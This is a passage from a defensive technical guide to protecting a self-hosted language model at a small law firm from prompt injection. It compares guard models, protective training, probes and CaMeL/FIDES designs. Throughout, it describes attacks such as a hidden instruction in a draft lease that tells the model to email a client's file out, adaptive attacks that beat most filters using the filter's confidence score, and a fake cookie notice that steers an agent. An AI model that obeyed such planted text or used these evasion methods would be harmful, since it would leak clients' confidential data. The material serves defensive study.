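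With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy in plain language, and the guard reasons through it before choosing a label. The law firm could forbid replies that give visitors a client's contact details, and change the rule later without retraining the guard. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that counts an answer as correct only if the guard applies several policies correctly at once. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 43.6%, and the much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better.

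A guard model also reads the attacker's text, so that text might manipulate it. In one of OpenAI's tests, users tried to make a model write a phrase that its system prompt forbade. The 20-billion-parameter guard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary model it was based on. OpenAI ran this test in a chat and advises against using the guard for chat, so the result may not carry over to classification.

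LlamaFirewall, Meta's free toolkit for agents, combines several checks. According to The Hacker News (2025), Prompt Guard 2 looks for jailbreaks and injections, a second component inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed, and a third scans the code the agent writes. In the abstract of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta describes the toolkit as a final layer of defence.

### Results on fixed attacks

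*PIArena* (2026) compared eight defences on 13 sets of document tasks, such as answering questions and summarising reports. It used each defence's published code and default settings. The table gives averages. Usefulness is the score on ordinary tasks with no attack, and the last column shows results for an attack that rewrote its text in response to the defence.

| Defence | Method | Usefulness | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
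|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard (2024) | Classifies the text | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the text | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | Watches for shifts in the model's attention | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspected instructions | 74% | 4% | 86% |
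| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspected instructions | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| SecAlign++ | Protective training | 58% | 7% | 21% |

Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost all input. Prompt Guard had a similar problem on one collection of web passages, where usefulness fell from 97% to 51%, a drop that isn't visible in its average. PISanitizer looked best in tests with the fixed attack, but the adapted attack succeeded against it 86% of the time.

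None of the usable defences did well when the planted text contained a false fact instead of an instruction. Such text misled the undefended model 81% of the time, and PIGuard made no difference. A filter would need the true rent-review date to catch a false one in a lease.

Detectors can also miss attacks that differ from their training examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the larger Qwen3Guard judged 91% of public test prompts correctly but only 34% of 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of a version of IBM's Granite Guardian fell by only about 6 percentage points. Prompt Guard 2 caught 44% of attacks in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) and about 2% in one of the web agent tests in *WebAgentGuard* (2026). Although its makers designed it to detect injections, it did no better in that web agent test than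 a version of Llama Guard, which caught 4%.

False alarms often come from particular words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. With three such words, Granite wrongly flagged 10.6% of prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7%. With one, Granite flagged 1.8% and Qwen3Guard none. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that models with protective training can also refuse harmless text because of particular words, or because of its position or topic. This could be a nuisance for lawyers, because contracts contain many commands, including commands to disregard earlier documents.

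### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the law firm's front end handles 100,000 messages, of which 100 contain an attack. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages.

| | Attacks | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alerts, 95 (8.7%) are real. If a dozen lawyers each send 30 messages a day, they will send 100,000 messages in about 278 working days, so the firm will get about four alerts a day and a real one about every three days. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

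The assumed detector is a good one. The three best models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) caught 96% to 99% of a fixed set of attacks at a threshold set for 1% false alarms. But the test had only 150 harmless messages, so a 1% rate means only one or two false alarms. Even the models with no false alarms at their normal setting could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.4%.

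A second, slower check can sort the alerts. At one second each, checking all 1,094 would take about 18 minutes of computing over the whole period. The second check could use the firm's main model, which adds delay but needs no extra memory. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), 15 models followed instructions planted in web pages a total of 11,035 times. In 74% of those cases, the same model flagged the page when the researchers separately asked it to classify the text.

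### Memory and delay

Most guards that return a label directly add less than a tenth of a second. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), several smaller guards took 14 to 37 milliseconds.

Guards that write out their reasoning are slower. *RealGuard* (2026) measured 792 milliseconds for one such guard with 8 billion parameters, and 57 milliseconds for a guard of the same size that keeps its reasoning internal. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) measured about 450 milliseconds per reply for gpt-oss-safeguard on an A100, a data-centre processor.

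These times come from different machines and software, so they are a rough guide. *The Mirror Design Pattern* found that Prompt Guard 2 took 49 milliseconds on average and more than 300 milliseconds for its slowest responses. In other tests, some guards hundreds of times larger took about as long as that average.

Memory may matter more than delay on a small server. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a guard with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB just for its weights, and one with 0.6 billion needs about 1.2 GB. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also fits in 16 GB, according to TechInformed, because its weights are compressed. The law firm might have to choose between a large guard and a better main model.

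A simple text classifier can run on an ordinary processor instead. The one in *The Mirror Design Pattern* took a third of a millisecond. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found ready-made guards unreliable across tasks, and it also favours training a simple classifier for the specific task. The firm can avoid some of the delay by scanning each document once, when it enters the file store.

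### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Protective training teaches a model to treat outside text as data rather than instructions. StruQ, an early method, gave outside text its own section in the chat template and trained the model to follow instructions only from the trusted sections. Its successor, SecAlign, trained the model to prefer answers that follow the intended instruction over answers that follow an injected one.

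*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) explains how to train a model to ignore instructions planted in data. A training example might combine a request for a recipe, the name of a dish as data, and an unrelated question planted in that data. The good answer gives the recipe, and the bad answer responds to the planted question. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely. The training adds no delay when the model is in use.

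SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards. Meta-SecAlign varied the position and used the model's own earlier answers as training examples. After this training, the same Llama model completed 84.5% of tasks, and the success rate of a fixed attack fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Most of the other models Chen and colleagues tested became slightly less useful.

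*PIArena* found a much larger drop in usefulness. With SecAlign++, the training recipe behind the first Meta-SecAlign models, the score on AgentDojo fell from 52% to 19%. The two tests probably used different models and settings, and an operator can't tell from either how a particular model will do on legal work.

The method depends on an honest user, so it doesn't stop jailbreaks or direct injection from a public chat page. It also depends on the front end putting outside text in the right section, which the front end can't do with an email that a lawyer pastes into the question box.

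### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences that covered prompts, training, filters and secret checks. They tested each one with attackers who knew how it worked and had plenty of computing power. The attackers included programs that revised an attack after seeing the result, and people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. The researchers mostly reused the tests from the original papers, so the rates below aren't a ranking.

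| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Prompt | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Prompt Guard, Protect AI, Google's Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Secret check | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On a selected group of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants, as a group, succeeded in every scenario.

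The attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score. Outsiders can't normally see this score on a hosted filter, but an attacker can download Prompt Guard and read the score on his own machine. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth running, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Later attacks did at least as well against the older filters. PIGuard let through 79% of attacks in *PIArena* and 92% within ten tries in *PISmith*. These tests used different tasks, so the rise may not be entirely due to better attacks.

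*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups under more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The one set-up that leaked nothing, across 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each reply before delivery. This check works well for a password, because code can search for known text, but less well for Harlow's willingness to pay more rent, which a reply can express in many ways.

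Some papers that introduce newer defences also test them against attacks designed to bypass them. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes parts of a document that have little to do with the user's question. An attack written to bypass it succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. This is a weaker test than one in which attackers revise their attempts hundreds of times.

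### Training on stronger attacks

The best response so far is the training method in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026). The paper identifies two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign: it trains only on simple attacks, and it keeps the model too close to its unprotected original.

To deal with the first, they had one language model write planted instructions for each training example and another score the results. They kept the best of 240 attempts and trained on that. The second weakness is in the formula that training tries to minimise:

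loss = −log σ(β(*G* − *G*₀))

*G* measures how much more likely the model in training is to give the good answer than the bad one when the input contains an attack. It is the logarithm of the good answer's probability minus the logarithm of the bad answer's. *G*₀ is the same measure for the original model, β is a constant (0.1 here), and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes *G* above *G*₀.

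Meta-SecAlign calculates *G*₀ from an input that contains the attack, which sets a low standard because the original model is vulnerable. SecPO calculates *G*₀ from the same input without the attack, so it reflects the original model's normal behavior.

If *G* has reached 10, and the original model scores −10 with the attack and 50 without it, Meta-SecAlign's loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13, which leaves little for training to correct. SecPO's loss is −log σ(−4), or 4.02, and its gradient is about eight times as large in the same direction.

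Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The adaptive attack, based on the search program in Nasr and colleagues' study, had up to 800 tries per case.

| Test | Unprotected | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack succeeds | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack succeeds | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
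| DTaP, strong fixed attacks succeed | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The AgentDojo tests repeated the user's request, a technique called sandwiching, so sandwiching on its own did not protect the original model. Chen and colleagues tested 1,838 cases from DTaP, a collection of harder cases from many kinds of work. In the 481 where the planted goal resembled the user's task, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

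This is strong evidence that training can help against an attacker who adapts. However, the 8.8% is seven successes in 80 cases, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%. The figures also come from SecPO's developers, and Meta-SecAlign looked almost as good on fixed attacks before others tested it harder. In SecPO's favour, one of its developers had worked on the earlier study's search program, and the team released its model and code for others to attack.

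That release also gives attackers a copy to practise on. Successful attacks on AgentDojo took an average of 227 tries and cost about $35, up from 109 tries and $6 for the unprotected model. In the main tests, the attacker could not read the weights, but an attacker can read those of a published model. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks computed from the weights produce unreadable text that a simple filter can catch, and they report better resistance to one such attack. Most of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also completed the user's task, so the user could easily have missed the attack.

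A single adaptive test isn't enough either. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a related method for models that reason step by step, reports that one adaptive attack succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. In SecPO's test, a different attack with 800 tries against the same method succeeded 86.7% of the time. Retraining with SecPO's stronger examples reduced that to 34.4%.

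### What a self-hosting operator can add

A self-hosting operator can retrain the model more extensively than a customer of a hosted service usually can. Retraining Qwen3.6-27B on SecPO's ready-made examples took seven hours on eight H200 data-centre processors, so it would be more sensible for the law firm to download the retrained model. A compressed 8-bit version runs on one graphics card with 32 GB of memory and resisted every fixed attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, but Chen and colleagues don't report adaptive attacks on it.

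The operator can also inspect the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether the model has just read an injection. It can add as little as 4 milliseconds of delay because the model has already done most of the computation.

Standard tests make probes look better at detecting prompt injection than they are. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied six open-weight models on AgentDojo. A classifier given only text lengths and the position in the conversation did almost as well as the probes. At the default setting, a standard probe flagged 80% of conversations that contained no injection but were otherwise identical to the injected ones.

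Adding such harmless conversations to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an attack, cut this to 17%. With a stricter setting based on normal traffic, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the model. In applications absent from its training data, it caught 82%. The law firm could therefore improve a probe by adding its own ordinary questions and contracts to the training data. The firm would need software that exposes the model's internal state. Kale and Vishwanath did not test the probe against attackers who try to evade it.

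*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) found that some internal signals show that an injection is present, while others show whether it is influencing the reply. A probe that reads the first kind can therefore raise an alarm even when the attack has failed. The firm would want that kind for screening documents and the second kind for deciding whether to hold back an email.

The firm has far fewer resources for defense than a hosted provider. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its computing to safety reasoning in some recent launches. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses a slower reasoning model on selected content. The firm could copy that design on a small scale, but it wouldn't have a provider's attack data. A provider sees attacks on many customers and can use one customer's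 attack to protect the rest. With only a dozen lawyers, the firm may see too few attacks to train or test a detector.

A provider can also update its filters for everyone at once, whereas a downloaded guard stays the same until somebody replaces it. The firm should keep a set of its own harmless documents and some known attacks, and run them through each new version before switching to it. The firm has no abuse team, so four alerts a day would probably go to whoever looks after the server.

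## System designs that limit a deceived model

Filters and protective training are meant to stop planted text from deceiving the model. Another approach is to assume that the text will sometimes succeed, and to use ordinary program code to limit what a deceived model can do. In tests, the strictest of these designs stop nearly every attack meant to trigger an action, but they also make the model less useful. In the largest test on open-weight models, the best-known design caused the models to fail more than half of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

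### Smaller permissions and separate sessions

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The law firm could replace its email tool with one that reads mail and another that only saves drafts for a lawyer to send. The document search could run under an account that can read files but not change or delete them. These limits have to be built into the tools, because a deceived model may ignore an instruction not to use a tool it has.

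OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. The partner may email anyone she likes, but the model working for her doesn't need the same freedom.

If the firm added a tool that runs code, perhaps to calculate rent increases, it could run that tool in a sandbox with no client files and no network access. A sandbox does little to prevent misuse of the email tool, which has to send messages out to work.

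Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, usually human approval. An email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without real private data, or sending only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked.

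A new session starts with an empty context, so text from an earlier session can't influence it. The firm could read the landlord's draft lease in a session with no client files or outgoing tools, and work on Harlow's file in another. Copying a summary from the first session into the second would undo the separation, because the summary could contain the planted instruction. A lawyer could safely copy over a rent figure or a date after checking it.

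Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege, and lists false answers, spam and ordinary mistakes by the agent among the problems the rule doesn't solve. Meta also says that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend sandboxing and confirmation of sensitive actions for every agent, but they expect tired or overloaded people to approve unsafe actions. An approval request is more useful if it is rare and shows exactly what will happen. For example, asking "Send this text to this address?" instead of "Allow email access?" gives the user a specific action to check.

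### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they propose six design patterns that restrict what an agent can do. In all six patterns, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at the law firm | What planted text can still do |
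|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Directing a visitor to the right web page | Nothing, if it is only in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside text | Emailing today's calendar to the partner | Change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Finding this month's invoices | Get its own document misclassified |
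| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Finding an address in a letter | Supply a false address |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program that calls tools and reading models | Comparing a draft with a file | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The front end removes the user's question before the model writes the answer | Quoting a fee to a visitor | Affect the answer, if it is in the retrieved data |

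Context minimisation targets direct injection. A visitor who tells the model to offer a discount cannot influence the wording of the answer if the front end has already turned the question into a database search and deleted the question. The other patterns mostly rely on the user's request being honest, so they offer little protection when a lawyer pastes a hostile email into the question box.

### CaMeL step by step

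CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. It extends the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the weakness that CaMeL's designers found in Willison's pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so they can't change its plan. But an instruction in the notes can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

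CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. If the partner asked it to find a surveyor's address in her last email and send her a reminder, it would work as follows:

1. The planner sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record the email's source and who may read it.
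3. The interpreter gives the email to the reader, a model with no tools, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The address gets the email's tags, because it was derived from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a function that examines the tool, the values passed to it and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call. It might allow known addresses and ask the partner about any other.

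A planted instruction can't add a line to the program, because the planner never reads that instruction. If the reader model returns a false address, the policy can still block the message.

The same model can be both planner and reader, called with different inputs, so one inference server is enough. Willison also describes using a hosted model to plan and a smaller local model to read, so the provider sees only the user's request. At a law firm, the request itself may be confidential, since it can identify the client and the dispute.

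### Security gained and tasks lost

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the original AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but find a larger drop in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the original cases. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own, less strict design.

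The most relevant test for self-hosters is in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which ran five defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model faced 929 AgentDojo attack cases, for a total of 13,935 per defence.

| Defence | What the model writes | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
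| None | | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on which tool calls to permit | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence of calls and a checklist of values | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which code checks against the request | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT all use code to enforce constraints written by the agent's own model. If the model writes a policy that is too loose, the code still enforces it, and an attack gets through. Larger models didn't solve this. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest, because larger models also followed planted instructions more often.

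When a model makes a mistake in a CaMeL program, usually nothing runs. IBM's Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce a working program in 68% of cases. CaMeL lets the model try up to ten times to repair a program, which helps explain why CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. On a self-hosted server, the extra tokens mean longer waits rather than a higher bill.

Gemma-4-12B did much better than the average. Under attack, it completed 55.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 63.4% without it, while successful attacks fell from 357 to none. An operator who wants to use CaMeL should therefore test how reliably a model writes these programs. The tool descriptions also need to state the format of each tool's results, because the planner writes code to handle those results without having access to them.

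Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that a small model doesn't have to write its own security rules. Fixed code separates the tools that only read from those that change something. The model must commit to any changes before it reads outside text. Code then allows a change only if every value that determines whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears exactly in the user's request.

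That final check reduces the share of ordinary tasks the models complete. When CapLite's developers removed it in a test on eight models, the completion rate rose by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. They tested their own system on a single benchmark, though the absence of successful attacks with the check in place follows from CapLite's rules and doesn't depend on a model's resistance.

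CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five hosted models on a set of professional tasks. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The full loss is probably larger, because the researchers used CaMeL without any policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

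### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a long-established security method that labels data and restricts where each label may go. Microsoft's version for agents is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In FIDES, one label records whether data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If the model combines *A* and *B*, only people who may read both may read the result:

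readers(result) = readers(*A*) ∩ readers(*B*)

Suppose the partner, her associate and the landlord's solicitor may all read the draft lease, but only the partner and her associate may read the note that Harlow would pay more rent. Then only the partner and her associate may read a summary of both documents.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The integrity policy allows an important action only if both the decision to take it and the values it uses came from trusted data. The confidentiality policy lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under this policy, code would block the summary from being sent to the landlord's solicitor, however persuasive the planted text was.

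FIDES plans one step at a time, showing the planner trusted results and replacing untrusted ones with variable names. When a task depends on what an untrusted email says, such as whether it asks for a meeting, FIDES can have a separate model read the email and answer only yes or no. A policy may then let the planner act on that answer. An attacker could cause a false yes, but couldn't use the answer to send the planner a new instruction.

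On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. Adding the same policies to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but cut its task completion from 84% to about 42%, averaged over the four settings. FIDES completed about 50% of tasks. The policies therefore stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted data, as FIDES does, recovered some of the lost task completion.

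The test made labelling easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The law firm has no list of the data types attackers will use, so it would have to treat everything from outside as untrusted, including old attachments in its own file store.

FIDES can also use a lot of tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Compared with the undefended agent, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens and FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because FIDES sends the planner the full history at every step.

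CaMeL is a much safer design, and it only slightly reduced the share of tasks completed by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model completed 24.4% of tasks without CaMeL and 22% on its first attempts with it. The 22% is (51 + 30) / 369, where the 30 are tasks that the benchmark always scores as successes. Foerster and colleagues instead report an improvement to 29.0%, but that figure counts a task as done if any of three attempts succeeded.

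### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call the planner didn't write, and that data can't go directly to a destination the policy forbids. These guarantees hold even if the attack deceives the model that reads the text, so rewording the attack hundreds of times doesn't help. They do depend on several other conditions.

The policy has to cover every route an attacker could use. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate that refused bank transfers to unlisted accounts. The gate checked fields with names such as "recipient", but the address fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so it would have missed them. CapLite avoids this kind of gap by checking every field of an action unless a rule exempts it, and by refusing tools it can't classify.

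Labels that mark data as untrusted have to stay attached when one agent passes the data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent summarised a database and passed the summary to another as part of its instructions. The second agent treated the text as its user's request and emailed the data to an outsider. In their tests, all such attacks failed when the system sent untrusted values through a separate channel that the second agent's planner couldn't read.

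Attackers must also be unable to bypass the checking code. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret through the steps it skips, and CaMeL does not track the code that retries failed programs. Their own system tracks every step, and the proof checker Lean has verified its security theorems. In the banking tests, attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave such indirect leaks out of scope, because blocking them all would largely stop an agent from communicating after it had read anything secret.

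Policies are hard to write for tools with broad powers. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that use a computer's command line and found that neither clearly reduced successful attacks, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A likely reason for this result is that one command-line tool can do almost anything, whereas a policy for a tool that only sends email can check the recipient.

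Costa and colleagues also assume that the model, its system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. On a self-hosted server, an intruder who altered the chat template could put instructions directly into the planner's input, so the design still needs an inference server that is closed to outside access and kept up to date.

Planted text can corrupt an answer even when every condition holds. For example, Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the reader return an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the content of a message to be trusted, but this would prevent any summary of incoming mail from leaving the system.

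Planted text can also steer an agent among the steps its plan already contains. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement got the agent to click through to the attacker's site, because the plan included closing cookie notices. Their additional checks did not reliably stop this. They argue that the attacker is still limited to actions the planner wrote, and that a person can inspect the plan before it runs.

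*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that inspection. Before any tool runs, the system checks the whole program against rules about the order of events. The law firm could require a lawyer's approval before every outgoing email, and the system would reject a program that lacked the approval step, though it can't check whether the lawyer will read the emails she approves.

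The CaMeL paper doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection. According to Willison, it acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent approval requests wear users down. He still prefers CaMeL to filters, because if a filter catches 99% of attacks, an attacker will look for the 1% it misses. He hopes that good default policies will spare users most of the work.

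### The draft lease at the law firm

If the firm adopts a CaMeL-style front end with reader labels on its client files, and the landlord's draft lease contains a hidden instruction to email Harlow's file to an outside address, the outcome depends on the partner's request.

| The partner's request | The planner's program | Effect of the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft with Harlow's file | Fetch both, have the reader compare them, show the result | The program has no email step, so nothing leaves. The comparison may be wrong |
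| Compare them and email the differences to the address in the draft | The same, then send the result to that address | The reader may return the attacker's address, but the policy refuses to send |
| Do what the landlord's covering email asks | None, because the request doesn't say what to do | Nothing happens |

In the email case, the system refuses for two reasons. The address came from an untrusted document, and part of the text came from Harlow's file, which outsiders may not read.

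If the partner typed the address of the landlord's solicitor herself, only the second ground would remain. The hidden instruction could make the reader include Harlow's willingness to pay more rent in the list of differences. CapLite would let that email through because it checks the recipient but not the text of the message. Reader labels would stop it, and the firm could take them from the permissions that already control its document search.

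The firm loses a useful task, which is having the assistant act on incoming mail. Harlow's property manager might email to ask for a copy of the signed lease to be sent to a surveyor, and the partner might want to tell the assistant to deal with it. The request is honest, but the action and the recipient appear only in the email, as they would in an attack. In many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked, a file likewise told the agent what to do. The partner would have to read the email and type the instruction herself. That is a small burden for a dozen lawyers, but it would defeat the purpose of a system meant to process hundreds of such emails a day.

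The policy would also block a legitimate reply to the other side that draws on Harlow's file. The front end could show the partner the recipient and the full text, then let her approve the reply. If she sends only a few such replies a day, she has a reasonable chance of noticing a sentence about the rent.

A small firm could get much of this protection without having its model write programs. If the email tool only saves drafts, a deceived model can't send email itself, though the partner has to read each draft before sending it. The chat page would also have to stop loading images from outside addresses, because the partner's browser could otherwise leak data by requesting them.
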